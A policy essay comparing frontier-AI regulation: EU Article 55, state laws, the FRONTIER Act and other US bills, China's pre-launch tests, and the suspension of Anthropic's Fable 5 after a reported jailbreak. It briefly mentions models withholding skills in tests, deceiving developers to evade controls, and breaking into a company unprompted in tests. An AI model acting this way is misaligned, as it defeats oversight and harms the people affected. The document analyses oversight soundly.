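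"State of the art" is vague, so the Code of Practice describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, according to Kodama and Chen. Meta declined, but Article 55 still binds it, so it must show compliance by other means. According to the Commission's guidelines, companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information and for access to test their models.

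Before release, a signatory assesses the model for four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capability; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Its evaluators should have enough staff and computing power, along with documents such as earlier test results. Where security allows, they may also need access to more than the model's answers, such as its activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works), the raw scores behind each choice of word, and the reasoning it writes before answering. Testers can't determine from a wrong answer alone whether the model lacked a skill or withheld it, and this material can help them find out. The Code calls for such access only as appropriate, so a developer has some room to give less.

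The signatory also sets a limit on how much risk it will accept, and commits to go ahead only if the model stays within it. It sends the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, a report on its evaluations and its reasons for releasing the model. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model is released. After release, the signatory monitors the model, gives some independent evaluators free access to it, and updates the report, generally at least every six months for its most capable models. The public may see only a summary of the report.

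The Act has a separate procedure, conformity assessment, for "high-risk" systems. These have a particular sensitive use, such as screening job applicants or running part of a medical device, whereas Article 55 covers general models that people might use for almost anything. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that it meets requirements such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The provider then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, the label that European law requires on products from toys to pacemakers. For most of the uses that the Act lists, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without needing a regulator's approval. An outside body takes part mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already needed outside assessment.

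The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July, delayed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act already requires the developer of a frontier model to test it, but does not yet require a conformity assessment from a company that sells hiring software.

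### Three state laws

American states have relied more on developers' own promises. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk, works with third parties and secures its model weights. The law doesn't prescribe any particular test, but a large developer that promises a biology evaluation in its framework breaks the law if it skips it. Any developer releasing a new frontier model must publish a transparency report, and a large developer must include a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

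SB 53 relies partly on employees to notice when a developer breaks its promises. It protects staff who work on risk from retaliation if they report a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. These provisions could reveal that managers quietly dropped a test, but only if an employee knows about it and is willing to report it.

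New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is close to the California law but requires more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports, as Kodama and Chen note. The detail is useful because it is easier to show that a developer broke a specific commitment than a vague one. A prosecutor could prove that a developer skipped three named biology tests, but would struggle to prove that it failed to take biological risk seriously.

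Illinois's SB 315 requires the developers it covers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, so discovering a breach will no longer depend on an employee brave enough to report it. The audits are more than a year away, and it is hard to say how much they will reveal.

### The FRONTIER Act, tier by tier

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would put much of this into federal law. It developed out of the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan. Analysts at the law firm DLA Piper saw the influence of all three state laws on that draft, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it. The table follows the bill's text (US House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

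| Tier | Which developers | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | A public report before or with each release; incident reports |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | A published framework; a yearly audit; quarterly summaries of risk from internal use; registration |
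| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation, with a report at least every six months |

The release report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions, the catastrophic risk assessments the developer made under its framework, their results, and the extent of third-party involvement. A substantial modification, such as publishing a model's weights, requires a new report. The developer may not knowingly mislead readers, though the bill protects reasonable statements made in good faith. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why and sends the full version to the Commerce Department.

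However, only large developers must have a framework, and the report covers only assessments made under one. A smaller developer without a framework could apparently publish a report with no risk results. The bill also lets a developer delay publication until a wider release if, for security reasons, it first shows the model to selected customers under secrecy terms. The developer must still send the report to the department by the time this preview starts.

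A large developer must explain in its framework how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests whether each model crosses them, and uses the results to decide on release and internal use. Every year, an independent auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied. The auditor must describe any material departure from the framework and the reason for it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The developer also sends the department confidential quarterly summaries on internal use. These can cover a model that never reaches customers, which a report tied to release would not.

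For very large developers, the outside check covers adequacy as well as compliance. A verification organisation assesses whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough, both for released models and for internal use. For example, it might find that a model's filters would not stop a determined novice from getting help with a pathogen, and recommend a stronger filter. The Commerce Department receives the report at the same time as the developer. The developer has 14 days to state what it has done or will do, and the organisation has seven more to say whether that is enough. If new information later overturns a favourable finding, the organisation must issue a supplementary report within a week.

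The bill is less clear about what happens if a developer responds that it will do nothing. It provides fines for developers that fail to respond or that mislead officials, and it requires the department to write rules on the circumstances "mandating corrective action". Depending on how strong those rules are, developers could be ordered to follow the assessor's recommendations or remain free to reject them.

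The standard for "good enough" is also looser than it may seem. Under the bill, a model passes if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A hypothetical model with $30 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion catastrophe has an expected harm of $5 billion, so it passes easily. It would pass even if a $10 million safeguard could halve the chance of the catastrophe. An assessor might still recommend the safeguard, but could not truthfully call it necessary to meet the standard. A standard that required developers to take every worthwhile precaution would handle this case better.

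None of these duties requires the government to approve a model. A large developer must register before it develops or releases frontier models, but the form only identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts. It doesn't describe the models, and the bill sets out no procedure for rejecting one. No audit or assessment has to precede a particular release. A very large developer could release a model a week after one six-monthly report, and the next report might not come for almost six months unless the assessor or the department acted sooner. The government could suspend a model only by an emergency order, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

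The duties would also take effect slowly. Large developers would have a year from enactment to publish a framework and hire an auditor. Very large developers would have a year from the day the department licensed its first suitable verification organisation, and the department would first have 180 days to write the licensing rules. If the president signed the bill in March 2027, the first required assessment might not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

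### Can a developer rewrite its own rules?

A duty to follow its own rules may not constrain a developer much if it can change them. Suppose a large developer's framework says it will not release a model until the safeguards have withstood 40 hours of attack by experts. A new model's safeguards fail after 25 hours, so the developer lowers the requirement to 20 and releases the model the next day. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have 30 days after the change to publish a justification, which could therefore appear weeks after the model. The auditor, who checks compliance with the framework, might find nothing wrong.

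The duty would still require the release report to include the result, so customers and journalists could see that the developer lowered its standard just after failing to meet it. If the developer had released the model on Sunday, under the 40-hour rule, it would also have broken the law, and changing the rule on Monday would not excuse that. But if the developer is willing to put up with the embarrassment, it can change the rule first and then release the model.

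Supporters reply that the government should set minimum requirements for frameworks. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write these requirements and would then review them every year. If the requirements included 40 hours of expert attack, the developer could not lawfully cut that to 20.

How well this works depends on whether the regulations set required levels or only list topics to cover. The bill says the regulations must address each subject a framework covers, such as risk thresholds and cybersecurity. If they only required developers to state a threshold, a developer could still choose 40 hours, 20 or 2. Setting the number in regulation would bring back the problem BSA raised, because officials would have to choose a test and keep it current. A reasonable compromise would let developers choose the test but forbid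 them to weaken a threshold for a model they have already started to evaluate.

The July text also leaves some doubt about how the regulations bind. Its section on frameworks lists what they must contain and sets the fines, but it doesn't say that frameworks must meet the minimum requirements in an earlier section. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says they must. A court would probably read the two sections together, but adding a sentence to the bill would remove the doubt.

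Very large developers face a further constraint because their assessors judge adequacy and need not accept the framework's own thresholds, so an assessor could report that 20 hours was too few. Article 55 of the EU Act has a similar effect because it ties evaluation to the state of the art, which a developer cannot change by editing its framework. For large developers below the top tier, the American regulations would be the main limit on rewriting a framework. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the official who writes those regulations, so an administration that disliked the law could keep them minimal.

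### The dispute over state law

The federal plan's proposal to override state laws, known as preemption, drew the most opposition. The June draft would have barred states from specifically regulating AI model development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that this could displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would also have affected a California law on disclosing training data, according to Saxena, although that law has little to do with catastrophes.

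An FAQ from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) described this as a way to "federalize" the three frontier laws, with state attorneys general still able to enforce the new rules. But on June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze, predicting that the industry would "weaponize" it in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

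The July bill has a narrower override with no end date. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States keep their general laws, their rules for companies and people that use AI, their protections for children and their own purchasing rules. According to a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, this won over the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had criticised the June draft. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, also praised the narrower override and the audit provisions in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces.

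Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) still objected to the override and complained that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. California's employee protections are not among the three areas the bill would override, so they would probably survive. But SB 53 protects staff who report breaches of its duties, and that protection would be less useful if the state could no longer enforce those duties.

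Two details of the July wording could cause trouble. It isn't obvious that a law already in force imposes "new" obligations, although the sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. The override also has no separate start date, so it would presumably apply from enactment, while large developers would have a year to publish federal frameworks. For up to a year, California might be unable to enforce a developer's existing framework, and the federal government would have no framework to enforce instead. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying the override until the federal duties begin.

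The industry argues for overriding state AI laws because developers sell the same model in every state. If each state sets its own deadlines, audit rules and report formats, a company must comply with all of them without making the model any safer. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites CCIA's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so merging three similar frontier laws would presumably save far less.

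Defenders of state laws can point out that the states acted while Congress did not, and that the federal sponsors then borrowed their ideas. The Trump administration has tried to restrain the states without a statute. In December 2025, an executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as preempted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this. Informal pressure may have worked better. In February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that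 a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, was "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate after clearing a House committee without dissent.

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal act does. Illinois could require two audits a year, for instance, but could not excuse a developer from the federal one. Someone would have to decide which law is more protective, which could be difficult if a state required stricter audits but allowed slower incident reports. The revision would also leave in place many of the differences between state laws that developers want to remove.

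According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, the revision would also expand incident reporting. It would add disclosure and audit duties covering recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to develop their own successors without much help from people. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Targeted News Service said in a notice that the full text would follow, but Trahan had not released it by November 29.

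The July bill had made little visible progress. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists nothing after July 23, when the House received the bill and referred it to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, which should help the version with a floor, but Trump could still veto it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in frontier safety rules but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

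## The case for government review before release

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could publish a model's weights months before the next outside assessment, and no emergency order could recall the copies. A model behind an interface is easier to withdraw, but the harm can continue after the developer shuts it down. For example, someone who used a chatbot to get working instructions for a pathogen would still have them.

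The main reason to put a government check before release is that a mistaken release may be permanent, while a mistaken delay loses some weeks of revenue and use. But most releases do no catastrophic harm, and the public would lose the benefits of earlier use every time. Suppose that one release in 200 would cause $50 billion of irreversible harm, and that a review would catch half of these cases. The review would then prevent an average of $125 million of harm per release, which would justify a delay that cost the public $100 million but not one that cost $200 million. Nobody knows the real figures, so much of the disagreement about review is over how likely a catastrophe is.

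The developer also has a stake in whether its model is judged safe enough to release. Test results are often ambiguous. A model might complete a dangerous task in two attempts out of ten, or only after hints, and someone has to decide whether that is too risky. Executives who have spent heavily on training and promised investors a launch date may, in good faith, judge such a result less risky than an official with no financial interest in the release would.

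Finally, some tests need knowledge that only the government has. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to the government technology publication MeriTalk. OpenAI accepts part of this argument in its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, which lists classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing among the government's unique capabilities. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on the blueprint, Khan (2026) warns that agencies still lack a workable way to use these capabilities in model tests. The need for classified knowledge is a reason for government testing but not for making it compulsory, since CAISI's voluntary tests can also draw on that knowledge.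 A mandate would also cover developers that decline to volunteer, and might give the government the power to act on a bad result.

### The American AI Security Act

Gottheimer, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the NSA, introduced the American AI Security Act with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, on November 10, 2026. In June, he had called Trump's order a step in the right direction but complained that its voluntary approach "lacks real teeth" (*Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). The bill has gone to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees and will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

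The Commerce Department would first write regulations for the models the bill covers, in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. Before releasing a covered model or a substantially modified version of one, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and release plan. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes the NSA's access as full.

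The NSA would then have 30 days to find out whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It could extend the review once by 30 days. If the NSA recommended changes, the developer would generally have to make them before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

The bill's effect depends on what the NSA can recommend. The agency might tell a developer to strengthen a filter, and someone would then have to check that the new filter worked. But if a model's dangerous skill can't be separated from its useful ones, as Mowshowitz argued about secure coding, no filter would be enough. In that case, the bill would amount to a veto only if the NSA could recommend against release altogether.

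Gottheimer and Lawler's rule lets a developer release its model if the NSA misses the deadline, whereas Schiff's MONITOR Act makes a developer that hears nothing keep waiting. Their rule prevents a slow office from holding up a harmless model, but a dangerous model could be released because several developers submitted models in the same week and the NSA ran out of time. A developer might also gain by answering questions slowly, unless the time the NSA spent waiting for answers didn't count toward the deadline.

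The NSA is a natural choice for judging cyber capability, since it knows how states attack networks. It also breaks into foreign networks, so it may see a model that is good at hacking as an asset as well as a danger. For biology and chemistry, it would probably have to borrow specialists. The bill's list of dangers mostly concerns what people could do with a model. It doesn't obviously cover a model that breaks into a company without being asked, as Gemini and Claude did during tests.

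### What the government could do with the result

The idea of government review predates the current models. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) would have created an AI Safety Review Office and barred developers from releasing risky models, but the bill is defunct. The more recent proposals all include government testing, or at least a government decision, and differ mainly in what happens after the test or decision.

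| Proposal | Who tests | What release depends on | If the review runs late |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Carrying out the NSA's recommendations | Developer may release |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Taking part and handing over materials | No deadline |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | In dispute | The government not blocking the model | No published text |
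| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Going through the evaluation, whatever it finds | Developer may release |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in September 2025. It covers any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier. On request, the developer would have to give the Energy Department the system's code, training data, weights and design details. The department, whose laboratories maintain America's nuclear weapons, would run classified tests using testers as skilled as sophisticated malicious actors, and give the developer a formal report. Anyone who released a system without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day.

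The bill bans release only for developers that don't take part in the evaluation, and it doesn't require a model to pass. A developer could learn from the report that its model would help terrorists and still lawfully release it. The bill also doesn't define when a developer has finished taking part. An official who wanted to delay a release could keep asking for more materials, and the developer would risk the daily fine if it released the model anyway. Transferring weights to the department is also risky, because one security breach there could expose several companies' models.

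The bill makes more sense as a way to gather evidence for a later law. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on standards and licensing, and update it at least once a year. The programme would also draft options for preventing or managing superintelligence, up to "potential nationalization". It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

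This also explains why the bill's list of incidents is so broad. It includes deception by the system, threats to infrastructure, and "loss of control", which covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that would include a customer-service bot that answers in French when told to use English. This definition is tolerable for collecting data but would be a poor basis for blocking a product. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out that the bill provides no new funding, and predicts that this "de facto regulatory scheme" would turn into active regulation.

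OpenAI's blueprint would make a CAISI evaluation compulsory, but a developer could still release a model against CAISI's warning. The warning could prompt another agency to act, and it would be damaging evidence if the model later hurt someone. Khan sees liability for severe harms as the backstop that would give the other duties consequences, but notes that the blueprint states it only as a principle. She also finds that the blueprint does not define "severe risk", a term on which several duties depend. Anthropic's plan from the same month borrows from aviation regulation and would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests.

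In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar were drafting a bill that would come closer to Anthropic's position. Their draft would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court, according to Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*. It would also create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would override state AI laws.

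The senators had not settled how much power the government would get, and as of September 14 they had published no text. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test models. Republicans lose their Senate majority in January, so Thune and Cruz will no longer control what reaches a vote.

Some lawmakers want the government to intervene before there is a finished model to review. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public from it, according to Crowell & Moring.

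### China's assessment before launch

China already requires an assessment before launch. Under its 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI, providers of services offered to the public that have "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*).

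The assessment mainly concerns the model's output. A Chinese technical standard from 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others include discrimination, commercial misconduct and breaches of privacy and other rights. The provider must ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer.

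China therefore has a working mandate with a written pass mark, and its AI industry has kept releasing models. This is useful evidence that a government can run compulsory testing before launch, but much weaker evidence that it can test for catastrophic risks, because judging whether an answer is politically acceptable is far easier than judging whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen. Carvao also warns that the Chinese system mixes safety with industrial strategy and political control, and that an American review without clear limits could gradually turn into licensing.

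### The comparison with drug approval

While the White House was drafting its June order, Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, said that developers might release future models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Encode, an AI policy group. The comparison is attractive because FDA review puts the burden of proof on the seller, who knows the product best. A drug company has to show that its drug is safe and effective, usually in trials that grow from a few dozen people to several thousand.

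A drug stays the same after approval, so a trial from 2020 still applies to a pill made in 2026, but an AI model may change within weeks of release. If the regulator reviews every change, a 30-day review of one version may still be running when the next is ready. If it reviews only substantial modifications, many small changes could add up to a model that nobody has reviewed.

Drug trials also have agreed endpoints, the results that count as success, such as fewer strokes in a trial of a blood-pressure drug. No comparable measure exists for a model's safety. Khan notes that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, recursive self-improvement, or even cyber and weapons capabilities. A regulator could still set a limit on a particular skill, such as how often the model completes a simulated network attack, but staying under that limit in tests would fall far short of proving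 the model safe.

The hardest part of a drug trial to reproduce for AI is the trial population. Drug trials work because a few thousand volunteers resemble the patients who will later take the drug, and because the side effects fall mostly on people who agreed to the risk. The worst harm from a model may come from one malicious user among millions, and it would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. If one user in a million would try to build a weapon, a trial with 3,000 random users would have about a 0.3% chance of including one. A limited preview is even less likely to include one, because the developer picks users it trusts. Testers therefore have to imitate attackers, and the results depend on how well they do it.

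Anthropic's aviation comparison suits changing products better, since regulators certify aircraft designs, review major alterations and can ground a fleet. But it still depends on engineers knowing what makes the product fail, and they know this much better for a wing than for a language model.

### Objections and replies

According to Carvao, Daniel Castro, who leads the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, warned that review could make innovation "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wants reviews to take a few days or weeks at most. Amodei estimates that America leads China by at most six to twelve months. If the lead is that long, a 60-day review would use up between a sixth and a third of it.

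That cost is real, but it would not grow with each model. If each model spends 60 days in review while the developer trains the next one, every release comes 60 days late, but the gaps between releases stay the same. This assumes that the developer can keep using the model under review for its own research, which is risky in itself. American rivals would face the same delay, so a careful company would no longer fall behind a careless one in the US. The requirement would be harder to enforce against Chinese developers. On paper, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would cover anyone who releases a system for use in American commerce, but Americans could still download the weights of Chinese models from abroad.

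Political misuse is a more serious objection. An administration could delay a model's release because its developer had refused a government contract or because officials disliked the model's answers about the president. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in March makes this fear hard to dismiss.

Supporters of review can argue that the government already interferes without a review law. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) called that month's expansion of federal oversight "unprecedented". The expansion included the export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its models. LawAI, which publishes legal analysis of AI policy, objects that officials improvised with powers designed for other purposes and gave Anthropic no due process. It wants legislation to fix these problems, whether or not the controls were justified.

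This is a good argument for a statute with defined grounds, deadlines and a right to appeal, but such a statute would constrain officials only if it also limited the powers they already have. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, for example, leaves export controls in place, so a developer could complete the bill's programme and still face them. A short list of dangers, as in Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, would at least force an official with a political motive to invent a security reason. Under the Senate draft, the developer could challenge that reason in court. However, the state is a better tester because it has secret knowledge, so its evidence may be classified, and the public would then have little way to tell an honest refusal from a political one.

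Review could also protect large companies from new competitors. Khan compares the blueprint's audits and evaluations to a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it enters the frontier. An established developer already has lawyers, secure facilities and staff who know the reviewers. A high threshold would exempt most small companies, and the government could pay for the tests. But a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it, which could take years.

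The last main objection is that reviews could give false assurance. Customers may take a completed review as proof that a model is safe, although the NSA would have looked for only a few dangers in 30 or 60 days. Developers would have an incentive to encourage that impression in their advertising. The government could reduce the problem by publishing what it tested for, even if it kept the results secret, and Congress could make clear that a review is no defence against a lawsuit. If the rule allows release after a missed deadline, the government should also publish which reviews it finished. Otherwise buyers could not tell a model that the NSA never tested from one that it had cleared.

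## The case for monitoring and stop powers after release

A government review ends before the public starts using a model, so it misses problems that appear only in ordinary use. Suppose a model wrecks a customer's files in one job out of every 100,000. A developer that runs 50,000 test jobs has about a 61% chance of never seeing the fault. If customers then give the model 10 million jobs a day, it will wreck files about 100 times on the first day. Customers also connect the model to software that no tester tried, and attackers can keep looking for a way around its safeguards as long as it stays on sale.

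Supporters of monitoring conclude that the government should watch released models closely and be able to stop one quickly. Unlike a review before release, a stop order halts only the model that proves dangerous. How much harm it prevents depends on how fast the harm builds up. If a faulty model does $10 million of damage a day, stopping it after five days limits the damage to $50 million, compared with $900 million if it runs for three months.

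A reliable way to stop a model might help developers sell it. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, said he expects developers that can shut down their agents to win customers in higher-stakes markets. That is a good reason for developers to build a way to stop their models, but they could build one without giving the government the power to use it.

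### Watching a released model

Evaluators can keep testing a model after release, and its results may improve as elicitation (the effort to bring out a model's full capability) gets better. A model that failed a biology test in March might pass it in September because someone has given it better tools. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could order a very large developer to get an extra outside assessment at any time, for instance after an incident.

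Usage monitoring covers what customers do with a model. Small AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers, and block those that look dangerous. The developer can also store conversations and search them for patterns that no single request would reveal, such as one person spreading the parts of an attack across several accounts. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for its Fable 5 model so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and it admits that the policy has real drawbacks with customers. A hospital or law firm, for example, may have good reasons not to want its prompts stored.

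Outside researchers can find problems that the developer's staff overlooked. Anthropic now runs a programme through which they can submit possible Fable 5 jailbreaks. But a researcher probing a model looks much like an attacker, so a developer's monitors may close the researcher's account. A law could require developers to give vetted researchers accounts for this work. It could also let researchers report to the government directly, because a developer may not want to act on a finding when doing so would be expensive.

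Incident reports are the main way for the government to learn of such problems. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. California's SB 53 generally allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

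The bill's text, from the US House of Representatives, lists four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, alters them or steals them;
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
- the developer loses control of the model;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

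The second kind leaves a large gap, because a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. If criminals used a model to steal $300 million, its developer might have nothing to report. The deadline also depends on when the developer learns of the incident, so a company that monitors its model poorly may lawfully report very late. A reporting duty therefore needs a monitoring duty too. Other developers would learn little from the reports, which are confidential. The department would send Congress only anonymised, aggregated information, once a year from 2028.

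### What drug safety surveillance adds

Drug regulators have combined approval with surveillance for decades. After the FDA approves a drug, it collects reports of side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers. These reports work well for detecting unusual injuries but badly when a drug makes a common illness more common, as happened with Merck's painkiller Vioxx. The FDA approved Vioxx in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Many older patients have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor had little reason to blame the pill, and researchers needed a comparison group to detect the increased risk.

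The same problem would affect AI incident reports. Someone will probably report a model that breaks into a company, but a model that makes ordinary fraud 5% more common may go unreported, because no single victim can tell that it played a part. Finding that effect would take a planned study, such as a comparison of fraud before and after the model's release among people with different exposure to it.

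Companies do not reliably finish post-release studies, even when they are required to. *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) examined studies dating from 2009 and 2010 and found that, after five to six years, companies had completed only about half of them and had not started about a fifth. Once a product is on sale, its maker has little reason to hurry a study that could hurt sales. Delay would matter more for AI, since a developer may replace a model within months, before a slow study produces results. A rule could make continued release depend on finishing the study by a fixed date.

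### The suspension of Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against cyber misuse, while Mythos 5, for a small group of trusted partners, had fewer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But on launch day the head of UK AISI's red team reported "substantial progress" towards one, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which is much less reassuring, though both statements could be true.

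Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, also found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) recounts an allegation by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The White House was also worried about China's access to the model, according to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026).

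At 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

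Anthropic disputed how serious the weakness was. It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, previously known software flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Anthropic also argued that withdrawing models over a finding like this would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the standard to every developer.

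Anthropic's fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said every other model it tested could do the same. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had much to gain from the result. The government had not publicly explained its order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) appeared, so outsiders could not judge which account was closer to the truth.

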